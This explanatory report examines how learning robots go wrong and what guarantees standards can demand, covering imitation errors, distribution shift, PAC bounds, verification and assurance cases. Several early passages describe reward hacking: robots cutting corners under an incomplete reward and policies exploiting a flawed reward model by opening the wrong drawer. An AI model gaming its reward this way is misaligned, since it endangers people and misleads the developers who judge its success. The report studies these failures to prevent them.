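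The joystick robot could not hurt anyone, but it damaged itself and its equipment. Its plastic gears wore out, and its jerky movements wore out a game controller that lasts for years when people use it. The researchers fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that releases a motor when it draws too much current. The robots then learned six games in about 145 hours of play without human help. Developers can restrict a robot's exploration in other ways too, but they have to let it make some mistakes.

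### A reward that pays for the wrong thing

The robot that learned to cut corners was trained with a reward that left out distance from people. Its developers could have spotted the omission by reading the reward, which had only two terms. Developers can't always do this now, because many use a learned reward model, a neural network that uses camera footage of an attempt to estimate how well the robot carried out its instruction.

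Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied what happens when such a model is slightly wrong. They told a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A common failure was to open the upper drawer instead, and the reward model, Robometer, gave this nearly the same score as a success. The researchers trained some policies in simulation against Robometer and others against the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then tested the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

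| Training | Right drawer, simulated | Right drawer, physical arm | Wrong drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reward training | 17% | 11% | 14% | 8% |
| Against Robometer | 27% | 18% | 25% | 24% |
| Against the true record | 31% | 20% | 16% | 10% |

(The simulated figures for trained policies combine five training runs and the physical ones three.)

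Developers usually check whether the reward model can distinguish successes from failures, and whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But most failures were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

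It may seem odd that training made the wrong drawer more common when the reward model didn't prefer it to the right one. The explanation is that the wrong drawer only has to score better than the attempts it replaces. In the type of training Luo and colleagues analyse, the ideal policy changes the frequency of each outcome according to

new share ∝ old share × e^(r/β)

where r is the outcome's average reward and β controls how closely the policy must stick to its old behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot takes a box to the right bed 15 per cent of the time and to the wrong bed 15 per cent of the time, and otherwise gets stuck. A reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With β at 0.5, deliveries to the right bed rise to 34 per cent, and deliveries to the wrong bed rise to 28 per cent. A developer who looked only at the first figure would be pleased.

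The researchers also tested the rule on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block. Before training, they used it to predict which of three arrangements would lead the policy to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. To stop policies from opening the wrong drawer in the first task, the researchers redrew each video with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that the mistake earned no reward. Policies trained on the redrawn videos opened the wrong drawer in 11 per cent of trials on the physical arm and still improved at the task.

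### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

A robot that learns from demonstrations can make errors even if every demonstration is perfect. Suppose staff record 1,000 trips down the corridor, and a patient in a wheelchair appears on one trip in 500. The recordings will probably include about two wheelchairs, and there is about a 13 per cent chance that they include none. Even two may not help much, because the training program reduces the average error over all the recordings, and errors on two trips in 1,000 add very little to that average.

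More recordings would help with rare cases, but not if they all come from the same circumstances. If a robot is recorded only by day, adding more trips provides no examples of night-time conditions. Developers of large models try to fill such gaps with data from other sources, but the most useful data are the hardest to get. *Vision-Language-Action Models* arranges the usual sources in layers, from abundant but generic material at the bottom to scarce recordings of the robot in question at the top.

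The robot may also learn the wrong lesson from the examples it has. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Success fell sharply when the researchers moved the object the robot was meant to reach for, so the models seem to have learned to reach for a location rather than for the object. Several of the models coped well when the researchers put extra objects on the table, which, taken alone, suggested that they had learned which object mattered.

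When the researchers then left the instruction blank, a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked it for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had always been to pick up the alphabet soup, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task. This is probably because each training scene always came with the same request, so a model could score perfectly in training without using the words.

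The delivery robot could learn the same habit at the pharmacy. If staff always demonstrated with the painkillers on the left of the counter, then "take the painkillers" and "take whatever is on the left" would fit the recordings equally well. If someone later put insulin on the left, the robot could take that instead. To prevent this, the demonstrators would have to swap the boxes while they record, which takes almost no extra effort if they foresee the problem.

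### How small errors accumulate

A robot's errors affect what it sees afterwards, whereas a program that labels photographs can mislabel one without affecting the next. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes this effect of a robot's errors as a feedback loop, since the robot's actions shape the sensor data on which it bases its later actions. If the delivery robot steers slightly too far to the right, its next camera image shows the corridor from a place where no demonstrator ever drove. The robot is therefore more likely to make another error, which may take it somewhere even less familiar.

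Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations the demonstrator encountered. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost over T steps. Then

J(robot) ≤ J(demonstrator) + εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the robot can get the equivalent of up to ten extra steps wrong. If errors did not affect later steps, it would get only εT, or 0.1 steps, wrong.

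The square appears because a longer trip has more steps where the first error can happen and more steps left to spoil afterwards. Suppose the robot never recovers from an error. An error at the first step spoils 100 steps, an error at the second spoils 99, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5. The worst case is twice that, because the same average error rate is possible when every error starts at the first step. If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong as it leaves its charging dock, and no chance of first going wrong later, its average is still 0.001 per step, but it loses all 100 steps on one trip in ten, or 10 steps per trip on average.

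The remedy is to show the robot what to do after it has gone wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger. The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then drives by itself, and an expert records what she would have done in every situation it gets into, including the one where its front corner is ten centimetres from the wall. The training program adds these answers to the original data and trains a new policy, and the cycle repeats. If the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself is also ε, the bound becomes

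J(robot) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uεT

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u equal to 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1. If the trip is twice as long, this doubles to 0.2, while the limit for plain imitation quadruples to 40.

The value of u depends on the task. If the expert needs three steps to steer the robot back to the middle of the corridor, u is about 3 and the limit is 0.3. If the wrong action breaks a tube of blood, nothing the expert does later will help, so u could be as large as T, and the limit would be 10 again. To collect its corrections, DAgger has to let a half-trained robot drive badly, so the developer must accept some errors during learning to avoid later ones.

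### Why steering is harder than choosing

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts each action as either right or wrong. This suits a robot that chooses between left, right and straight on, but a real robot's steering angle can take any value. If the demonstrator steers 3.2 degrees left and the robot steers 3.2001, the bound counts the robot's action as wrong. A learned policy will almost never match the demonstrator exactly, so the error rate ε is practically 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured how large the errors are instead of how often they happen.

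They found that the result can be much worse than a square. For some tasks, any sufficiently simple policy that learns only from demonstrations will have an error on the job of at least a constant times

1.05^T × ε

up to a fixed cap, where ε is now the size of the error that a good algorithm would make on the demonstrator's own path. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 131. One can picture a robot that overcorrects, so that each deviation from the path is 5 per cent larger than the last. A deviation of one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps, and would reach a metre and a half after 150 if the wall didn't stop it.

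The result is surprising because it holds even for stable systems, in which the effects of a small disturbance die away. The proof relies on pairs of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. For example, two delivery robots might behave identically in the middle of the corridor but respond differently to steering near the edge. The demonstrators drove well and stayed in the middle, so the recordings don't show which robot they were driving. A correction that brings one robot back to the middle pushes the other further out, so any correction the policy learns will be wrong for one of them. In the researchers' simulation of such a task, a robot that didn't steer at all eventually did better than every learned policy they tried.

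This result is for the worst case. The 5 per cent comes from a task the researchers constructed for the proof, and nobody has measured it on a hospital robot. The proof also covers only simple policies, which react smoothly to the current situation and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere, and many recent robots use more complicated ones. However, the researchers show that if the system can be unstable, like a robot balancing on two legs, no method that learns only from an expert's normal demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth in error.

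In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two remedies that developers already use. In action chunking, the policy outputs several actions at once, and the robot carries them all out before taking new sensor readings. This prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable by itself, because the policy has fewer opportunities to overcorrect. The second remedy adds small random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands while she drives, so she has to keep correcting the robot and the recordings show how to recover. It works even if the system isn't stable by itself, as long as the demonstrator can keep it under control, and unlike DAgger it doesn't require running a half-trained robot on the ward.

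Chunking makes a robot slower to react, which is a disadvantage when it works near people. If the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second and carries them out in groups of eight, it can drive for 0.8 seconds without reacting to anything new. In that time, the gap between it and a person walking towards it would shrink by about two metres. The developer would need a separate stop function that keeps monitoring the robot's surroundings while the policy carries out each group.

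### The same task in a slightly different room

Accumulating errors are one cause of distribution shift, since they lead the robot into unfamiliar situations. More often, the cause is a change in the robot's surroundings or setup, such as someone replacing the lamps, moving the furniture or knocking the camera.

Fei and colleagues measured the effect by changing one thing at a time in LIBERO's tasks. They moved the camera, started the robot's arm from a different position, changed the lighting, or moved objects and added new ones. They also varied the instruction, the background and the image noise. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for four of the ten models.

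| Model | Nothing changed | Camera | Arm's starting position | Lighting | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

The ranking changes with the conditions. π0 beat π0-fast by nearly nine points under standard conditions, but when the camera had moved, π0 failed five times out of six and π0-fast succeeded four times as often. A hospital that chose between them on the standard score would have picked the one more likely to fail after a cleaner bumps into the camera.

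Newer models are much less fragile. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.8 per cent of the standard tasks and in 80.0 per cent of 10,030 altered versions, without extra training for them. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 98.2 per cent of the standard tasks and 87.8 per cent of the altered ones. With the arm in a different starting position, it succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.6 per cent for π0. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult. Both models still fail six or seven times as often on the altered tasks as on the standard ones, so the standard score is a poor guide to the failure rate in a changed room.

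The researchers ran all these tests in simulation and tried only alterations they had thought of. A hospital therefore can't use the results to predict how often a robot will fail on its wards. The results are more useful for identifying which changes to worry about.

### From simulation to the ward, and from one robot to the next

A developer who trains a robot in simulation deliberately creates a shift between training and real conditions. Suppose the simulated floor is always dry, so the delivery robot can stop within 15 centimetres. The robot learns to begin braking 20 centimetres from a bed, since braking earlier would waste time. On a freshly mopped floor it needs 26 centimetres to stop, so it hits the bed. The policy is nearly optimal for the floor it learned on. Training tends to remove any safety margin that the reward doesn't encourage, so even small inaccuracies in the simulator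 can matter.

In the drawer experiment, success rates on the physical arm were about two-thirds of those in simulation, whether the policies had trained against Robometer, against the true record, or against neither. The simulated success rates were too high, but they ranked the policies correctly. The policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer almost as often on the physical arm as in simulation, so this error carried over more than the skill did. With 120 trials per row, these proportions are rough.

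Training on a real robot avoids the simulator's mistakes, but the learned policy may still work less well on another robot. Javed and colleagues trained their joystick robot for six hours on each of the six games, then moved the policies to a second robot built from the same parts to the same design. The policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the second robot moved the paddle towards the ball but consistently missed it by a little, apparently because slight differences in the motors or the joystick spoiled the timing.

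This is a problem for a manufacturer that trains one delivery robot and copies its policy to a thousand others. The copies have the same software and pass the same inspection, but some may stop a few centimetres later than the original. In the two games where the researchers let the policy keep learning on the second robot, its performance improved.

### Learning that continues after release

Further learning can also make a robot worse at something it used to do well. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to squeeze damp boxes harder than dry ones. A one-kilogram box needs about 12 newtons from each finger if it is dry and 25 if it is damp, and the robot uses a little more than that in both cases. It then spends the summer on a ward where every box is dry, with a reward that deducts points for dented cardboard. The training program adjusts the policy towards a gentler grip. Many of the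 numbers it adjusts also affect how the robot handles damp boxes, but the training data no longer includes any damp boxes to correct the effect. By autumn the robot drops damp boxes because it squeezes them with only 18 newtons per finger.

A robot that keeps learning from new experience can lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It is a form of the problem with unrepresentative examples, except that the examples used to be representative. A partial remedy is to keep old experience and mix it with the new. In Javed and colleagues' robot, each adjustment used the four most recent recorded moments and 12 chosen at random from the whole store. A hospital that did this would have to keep old recordings of its corridors, which would include patients.

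A robot can also drift because it influences the data it learns from. If it frightens patients, some will avoid the corridor when it is due. The robot then meets fewer people, learns that the corridor is usually empty, and drives faster. Every update fits the latest data, and the number of near misses may fall for a while. Only a comparison with records from before the robot arrived would show that the patients had changed their habits.

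In the joystick experiment, further learning helped the policy adapt to its new body, so a hospital might still want to allow it. Javed and colleagues don't report whether the adapted policy still worked on the first robot. A hospital that moves its robots between wards would want to know this, though it doesn't matter for a game.

### What better hardware would change

Computing ability and functional capacity do affect learning errors, but much less directly than they affect a worn memory cell or a weak gripper.

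| Kind of error | Would better computing help? | Would greater functional capacity help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful exploration | Yes, if it moves more of the practice into simulation | Softer, lighter parts make each error less harmful |
| Incomplete reward | No, and it may make things worse | Only if a new sensor can measure what the reward left out |
| Too few or unrepresentative examples | It allows training on more data, but can't supply missing cases | A new sensor can help tell cases apart, once there are examples of both |
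| Accumulating errors | Not much | Yes, if motor controllers make the robot's movements stable |
| Distribution shift | Partly, through larger models and more varied simulation | Often |
| Forgetting and drift | Yes, if it allows the robot to store and replay old experience | Not much |

The best evidence for the last column comes from Fei and colleagues, who tested OpenVLA-OFT with and without a camera on the robot's wrist. When they moved the main camera, the robot succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time with the wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without it. Moving the main camera hardly changes the view from the wrist, so the robot still has one familiar picture to work from.

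An incomplete reward is the clearest example of an error that perfect hardware would not fix. A faster computer would help the robot that cuts corners find the highest-reward path sooner, and better motors would help it follow that path more exactly, perhaps even closer to the wall. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more effectively. Similarly, the robot that takes whatever is on the left of the counter may have cameras sharp enough to read the label on the insulin, but its training gave it no reason to read it.

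Even a hardware upgrade can cause errors. If a hospital replaces the delivery robot's camera with a sharper, wider-angle one, every image will differ slightly from those the robot learned from. For a policy as sensitive as π0, that could be as disruptive as knocking the old camera out of place. The hospital would have to repeat the robot's tests and might have to retrain it.

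## Whether a learned behaviour can be guaranteed before release

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, argued that the makers of a learning robot may be unable to honestly guarantee how it will behave in normal use, because they can't predict exactly what it will do. A hospital buying a delivery robot, for example, would want the manual to include such a guarantee. The paper is mainly about who should be responsible for damage, but its argument about prediction also matters for standards. If the argument is right, a standard that requires a guarantee for learned behaviour may be impossible to meet honestly.

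### The argument from prediction

The argument has five steps:

1. Homes and offices vary too much for programmers to write a rule for every situation, so the robot has to learn general rules from a limited number of examples.
2. Many different rules fit the same examples, so a learning program needs background assumptions to choose between them. One is that the examples are representative of what the robot will meet.
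3. Nobody can prove these assumptions. Justifying them seems as hard as justifying the conclusions that scientists draw from past observations about future ones.
4. Good test results don't settle the matter, because a learned rule can fit both the training and the test examples and still be wrong elsewhere.
5. The makers therefore can't be sure what the robot will do in its normal working conditions.

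The robot that learned to take whatever was on the left of the pharmacy counter illustrates the second step. *Learning robots interacting with humans* (Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, 2008) extends the argument to personal robots and adds that learning by trial and error also depends on correct assumptions about the robot's surroundings.

The conclusion is less damaging if makers only need to predict how often a robot will go wrong. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Marino and Tamburrini considered this possibility and examined the branch of mathematics that comes closest to providing such estimates for learned rules.

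### How many examples are enough?

The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning dates from the 1980s. A rule is "approximately correct" if it is wrong in at most a small share ε of cases. Learning is "probably" successful if the chance that misleading examples lead to a worse rule is at most δ.

Suppose a program has a finite set H of possible rules for when the delivery robot should stop, and one of them is right. The program sees m independent examples and picks a rule that fits them all. A rule that is wrong more than a share ε of the time has a chance of less than (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting every example, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule in H survives is therefore less than |H| × e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules. This is no more than δ if

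m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 2²⁰ rules (about a million), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the program needs (13.9 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 1,690 examples.

For a neural network, the number of rules is the number of ways to set its parameters. A small network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the formula gives 2.2 billion examples. Collecting them at one per second would take 70 years.

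The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but the network may need fewer, because the formula allows for every possible setting, including those that training would never produce. Developers can also avoid the problem by testing the finished network on new examples. They then have only one rule to check, whatever the size of the network, and since ln 1 is zero, they need 3.0/0.01, or 300 examples without an error. This is the same calculation as for a run of successful deliveries.

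However, the examples have to be new. If developers train 20 versions, test them all on the same examples and release one that passes, they need 600 examples instead of 300. If they look at the mistakes and retrain the network to remove them, they can't use those examples as evidence again. Marino and Tamburrini's worry about rules that fit the test data too well is therefore justified, but developers can deal with it by setting aside some data they can't access.

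### Rules that no program can learn

Marino and Tamburrini also object that some simple kinds of rule are provably not PAC-learnable. Their example, from Pitt and Valiant (1988), is a rule made of two lists of conditions joined by "or". For the delivery robot, such a rule might be "stop if there is a person and the person is close, or if there is a bed and the bed is moving".

The example is weaker than it looks. The result applies only if the program must write its answer in the same form as the rule, with two lists joined by "or". It also depends on an assumption that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved, that certain problems have no fast solution. A program that may use another form can write the same rule as

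(person or bed) and (person or moving) and (close or bed) and (close or moving)

This form is easy to learn. The program starts with every possible condition of one or two facts, and deletes each one that is false in an example where the robot should stop. With 20 yes-or-no facts about a scene, it has only 800 conditions to check, including negative ones such as "not moving". But more rules can take this form, so the formula requires about 56,000 examples instead of 4,700.

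Whatever the form, a program probably cannot learn every rule that a computer can carry out quickly, because it could then also break good encryption. But if a rule is too hard to learn, the robot will probably fail its tests, and the developers will find out before release. This is much less dangerous than a robot that passes its tests for the wrong reasons.

PAC learning in its basic form also assumes that the examples contain no mistakes and that the program can express something close to the right rule. Marino and Tamburrini point out that nobody can check whether these assumptions hold for a task such as recognising tigers in photographs. Later versions drop both assumptions but need more data. A developer would need about 88,000 examples to estimate the error rates of all 2²⁰ rules to within one percentage point.

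Even then, the error rate shows only how often the robot disagrees with the people who labelled the examples. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite a study of a program that examined eye scans. It made 30 per cent fewer errors when the labels came from three specialists who had resolved their disagreements than when they came from a majority vote of the same three.

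### Examples from the wrong conditions

These calculations are valid only if the examples come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on 300 daytime trips, which limits its daytime error rate to about 1 per cent. If one trip in 20 is at night, the detector could be wrong on all of those, so the limit for the whole service is about 6 per cent. Another 3,000 daytime trips without a mistake would lower that only to about 5 per cent.

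Marino and Tamburrini compare the problem of showing that examples are representative to the philosophical problem of induction. In this general form, the objection applies to any machine. Brake manufacturers also assume that next year's steel will behave like this year's, and people still buy their brakes. In practice, the objection is stronger for learned behaviour, which can depend on details that nobody thought important. For example, a learned policy may fail after someone moves the robot's camera.

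In *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, Schiaffonati argues that designers need new forms of experiment to find out how robots will perform in unknown settings, in place of the trial and error they use now. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing with a shadow deployment, a cautious option in which the new system runs in the real surroundings while an established one stays in control. For example, a hospital could fit the detector to a trolley that a porter pushes and compare its output with what was in the corridor.

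This works less well for a navigation policy. The porter's route determines the policy's inputs, so the trial would never show what happens after the policy's own first mistake. Testing that requires letting the policy drive, perhaps at walking pace with someone's hand on the stop button.

### Rare errors may be the worst ones

Suppose two robots have person detectors with the same error rate, ε, and each is wrong once in 100 encounters. One detector sometimes mistakes a linen trolley for a person, so the robot stops, while the other sometimes mistakes a person for a linen trolley, so the robot drives on. Marino and Tamburrini note that PAC (probably approximately correct) learning does not guarantee that the unlikely errors won't be disastrous.

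Replacing the error rate with an average severity score helps only a little. If a broken vial scores 0.01 and an injury scores 1, a limit of 0.01 on the average score per trip would allow a broken vial on every trip, but also an injury on one trip in a hundred. Developers need a separate limit for each serious kind of error, and the limit for injuries is too low to confirm by testing alone. Statistics about the learned component are therefore not enough to answer this objection.

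### Guarantees for whole policies

Counting the possible settings of a network ignores how much training has actually changed it. PAC-Bayes methods measure that change. Before seeing any data, the developer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies. Training turns it into a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy at random from P. If the cost of each trip lies between 0 and 1 and training uses N environments, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

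true average cost ≤ average training cost + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P has moved from P₀. Even a network with a million parameters can have a small penalty if training has barely changed them.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied this to robots. Each of their examples is a complete run in a new environment, so the cost includes any errors that build up along the way. In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to cross an area containing 20 to 40 cylinders, using one of 50 steering rules. The researchers set δ at 0.01 and calculated a slightly tighter version of the bound.

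| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Estimated true success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The method also worked for a neural network that chose how a simulated arm should grasp objects. After training on 2,000 objects, the network had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6 per cent, and it grasped 82.0 per cent of 1,000 new ones. An ordinary test would have given a better guarantee here, because 820 successes in 1,000 attempts imply, with 99 per cent confidence, a true rate of at least about 79 per cent. PAC-Bayes is more useful when examples are too scarce to set any aside for testing. The penalty for moving away from P₀ also seems to have improved the learning, since a similar network trained without it grasped only 78.0 per cent of the new objects.

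The researchers also flew a small drone through obstacle courses. They had calculated a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to test it closely. The drone carried no obstacle sensor, so a tracking system worked out what such a sensor would have measured. Strictly, the guarantee covered only simulated courses like those used in training.

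Majumdar and colleagues derived another bound for conditions that differ from training by a limited amount. They trained the wheeled robot among mostly narrow obstacles and tested it among obstacles whose average radius was 11 centimetres greater. With 5,000 training environments, they could guarantee 80.3 per cent success, and the true rate was about 91.8 per cent. The developer has to set the limit on the difference beforehand, again as a KL divergence. This is possible in a simulator, but nobody knows how much a hospital ward will differ from the training conditions next year. The divergence is infinite if the ward contains anything that could not have appeared in training, such as a new model of wheelchair.

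Research on these methods continues, and they still depend on the data in the same way. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) treats how the data arose as central to any meaningful guarantee. *PAC-DP* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes to diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a movement, and reports higher success rates than standard training, especially with little data. But it bounds the training loss, and because small errors accumulate, a low loss doesn't ensure that few tasks fail.

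### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that no tester would think of trying. Suppose a tiny network sets the delivery robot's speed, in metres per second, from the distance x to the nearest person in metres:

speed = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.2)

The developer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.3 when x is between 0 and 1. A quick method treats the two terms separately. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.8, so the method can show only that the difference is at most 1, and the proof fails. A slower method splits the range at x = 0.2. The second term is zero below that point, so the speed is at most 0.2. The speed is exactly 0.2 above it, so the requirement holds across the whole range.

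Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 20 units give up to about a million and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even so, researchers have verified neural networks of about 300 units for ACAS Xu, which gives unmanned aircraft steering advice to prevent collisions, using programs that rule out large groups of cases at once. Hawkins and colleagues describe proofs that the networks give no inconsistent advice within regions that should produce a single piece of advice.

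Verification programs can handle much larger networks when the range of inputs is narrow than when it is wide, so there is no single limit on size. A policy with billions of parameters is still far too large for a proof about everything it might do.

Camera images create another difficulty, because developers have to state the requirement mathematically. ACAS Xu's inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so "if another aircraft is close on the left" is easy to express. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a patient. Developers can instead prove that a network's answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than, say, 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this is little evidence of how the network will perform in the rain.

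Farrell and colleagues describe a project on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. The researchers verified parts of the complete control system and the neural networks that interpret sonar images, and added monitoring during missions. They also set out a structured argument for why the vehicle could be trusted, which is necessary because proofs and test results do not show whether their own assumptions are true.

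### Making the assumptions explicit

An assurance case is a written argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, helps developers build one for a learned component, such as a detector that recognises people in the delivery robot's camera images. The method has six stages, and developers often have to return to an earlier one.

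In the scoping stage, the developers work out what the detector must do, such as report the correct position of anyone within three metres. The requirements can be less strict if a conventional sensor can also stop the robot. In their argument for this stage, the developers state their assumption that the safety requirements for the whole robot are correct, and leave the evidence for that to the robot's overall safety case.

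The next stage turns this need into measurable requirements, which must cover both performance and robustness, meaning how well the detector copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training examples. For a driverless car, Hawkins and colleagues suggest detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and throughout a stated range of lighting. Experts then review the requirements, or simulate a vehicle that meets them to see whether it is safe. If a simulated delivery robot with a 93 per cent accurate detector keeps hitting people, the developers learn that the figure is too low before they collect any pictures.

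The data stage deals most directly with the worry about representative examples. Developers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and then check it. In one example, a system has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A computer can list the combinations with no pictures, and the developers must either fill those gaps or explain why they don't matter. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues mention a program for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6 per cent). Counting can't reveal a gap in a category that nobody thought of, but it gives outsiders a specific list to criticise instead of a general claim that the examples are representative.

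During model learning, developers record why they chose the network type and settings, and compare candidate versions on internal test data. If none is good enough, they go back to the data or the requirements.

Verification uses a third set of data that the developers have never seen. Where the risk is high, a separate team or organisation may carry out the verification. The people who collect this set try to make the detector fail, for example by including combinations of bad weather and unusual traffic that are rare in ordinary recordings. This helps find faults, but it makes the measured error rate a poor estimate of the rate in normal use. A developer who wants to claim an error rate of at most 1 per cent in normal use also needs a random sample from ordinary service.

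In the deployment stage, developers install the detector and test the complete robot. They must also monitor whether the main assumptions hold for as long as the robot is in use. If the detector was trained only in good light, the robot needs a light sensor and a safe response when the light is too dim. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that hands control back to its driver. The delivery robot has no driver, so it might slow down and rely on its conventional sensor.

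The developers also have to design the robot to tolerate the detector's mistakes. They could take a majority vote over several images. If a detector is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a vote over five images is right 94 per cent of the time. But errors in consecutive images are rarely independent, and a detector that misses a wheelchair in one image will probably miss it in the next four.

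AMLAS addresses part of Marino and Tamburrini's argument. It requires developers to write down the background assumptions, some of which the robot can check while it works, but it doesn't prove them. Its first version leaves important parts of the argument to other guidance, including whether the test equipment is similar enough to the finished system. It also focuses on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers and all training takes place before release. Hawkins and colleagues expect some of it, mainly the guidance on requirements and data, to help with reinforcement learning.

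The method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the method produces. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that developers have nevertheless used the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

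### What a standard can reasonably demand

Marino and Tamburrini are right that nobody can promise exactly what a learning robot will do. A standard can still require a narrower guarantee that specifies the error, the conditions, the highest acceptable error rate and the confidence level. For the delivery robot, it might be: "On floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.35 and in light of at least 100 lux, the robot passes within 80 centimetres of a person on no more than one trip in 100, with 95 per cent confidence." The evidence would be 300 trips without a close pass, or a longer series with a few close passes. In either case, the trips would be chosen at random from ordinary service and not used in development. For a policy, each test example has to be a whole trip, because testing decisions separately would miss errors that accumulate.

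A standard should not accept this kind of evidence for errors that could kill or seriously injure someone. If the robot meets a hundred people a day and its detector misses one in 100, it will miss about one person a day. Whether that person gets hurt depends on the conventional stop function. Engineers can analyse that function with the usual methods, and it may be simple enough for a formal proof. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has been similarly cautious. Its first usable guidance on machine learning covered only applications that assist a person, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

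The standard should also require an assurance case that lists the assumptions behind the figures and, for each important assumption, gives a way to detect when it fails and a safe response. Retraining the policy or fitting a different camera should suspend the guarantee until someone has repeated the 300 trips.

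## Limits on what a robot may do while it learns and after

Three hundred trips without a close pass show that a delivery robot rarely goes wrong, but not what it will do when it does. Even without knowing that, engineers can restrict the robot so that a bad decision does little damage. A fence around a factory robot, for example, keeps people out of the arm's reach, whatever makes the arm swing out. A hospital can't fence off a robot that shares a corridor with patients, so the developers have to build the limits into its training or its software.

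### Limiting the average

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises one total, so a developer who wants to discourage close passes has to put a price on them. A price of 100 points looked ample for the delivery robot, but it failed at night. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the harm separate from the reward. The developer defines a cost and a limit d, and the training program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward for which

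expected cost ≤ d

Suppose the hospital accepts an average of one pass within 80 centimetres of somebody per day. The robot turns 100 corners by day and 100 by night. If it cut them all, it would make an average of two close passes by day and 0.2 by night, when they are ten times rarer. Cutting a corner saves two seconds at any hour, so the best policy within the limit is to cut all 100 corners at night and 40 by day, for an average of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 close pass.

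One common way to find this policy is to deduct λ points for each close pass and adjust λ during training. The program raises λ while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it while the robot is below the limit. In this example λ settles at 75, the penalty that just cancels the points gained by cutting a corner by day. The developer doesn't have to guess that number, and a ward sister can judge "one close pass a day" much more easily than "75 points".

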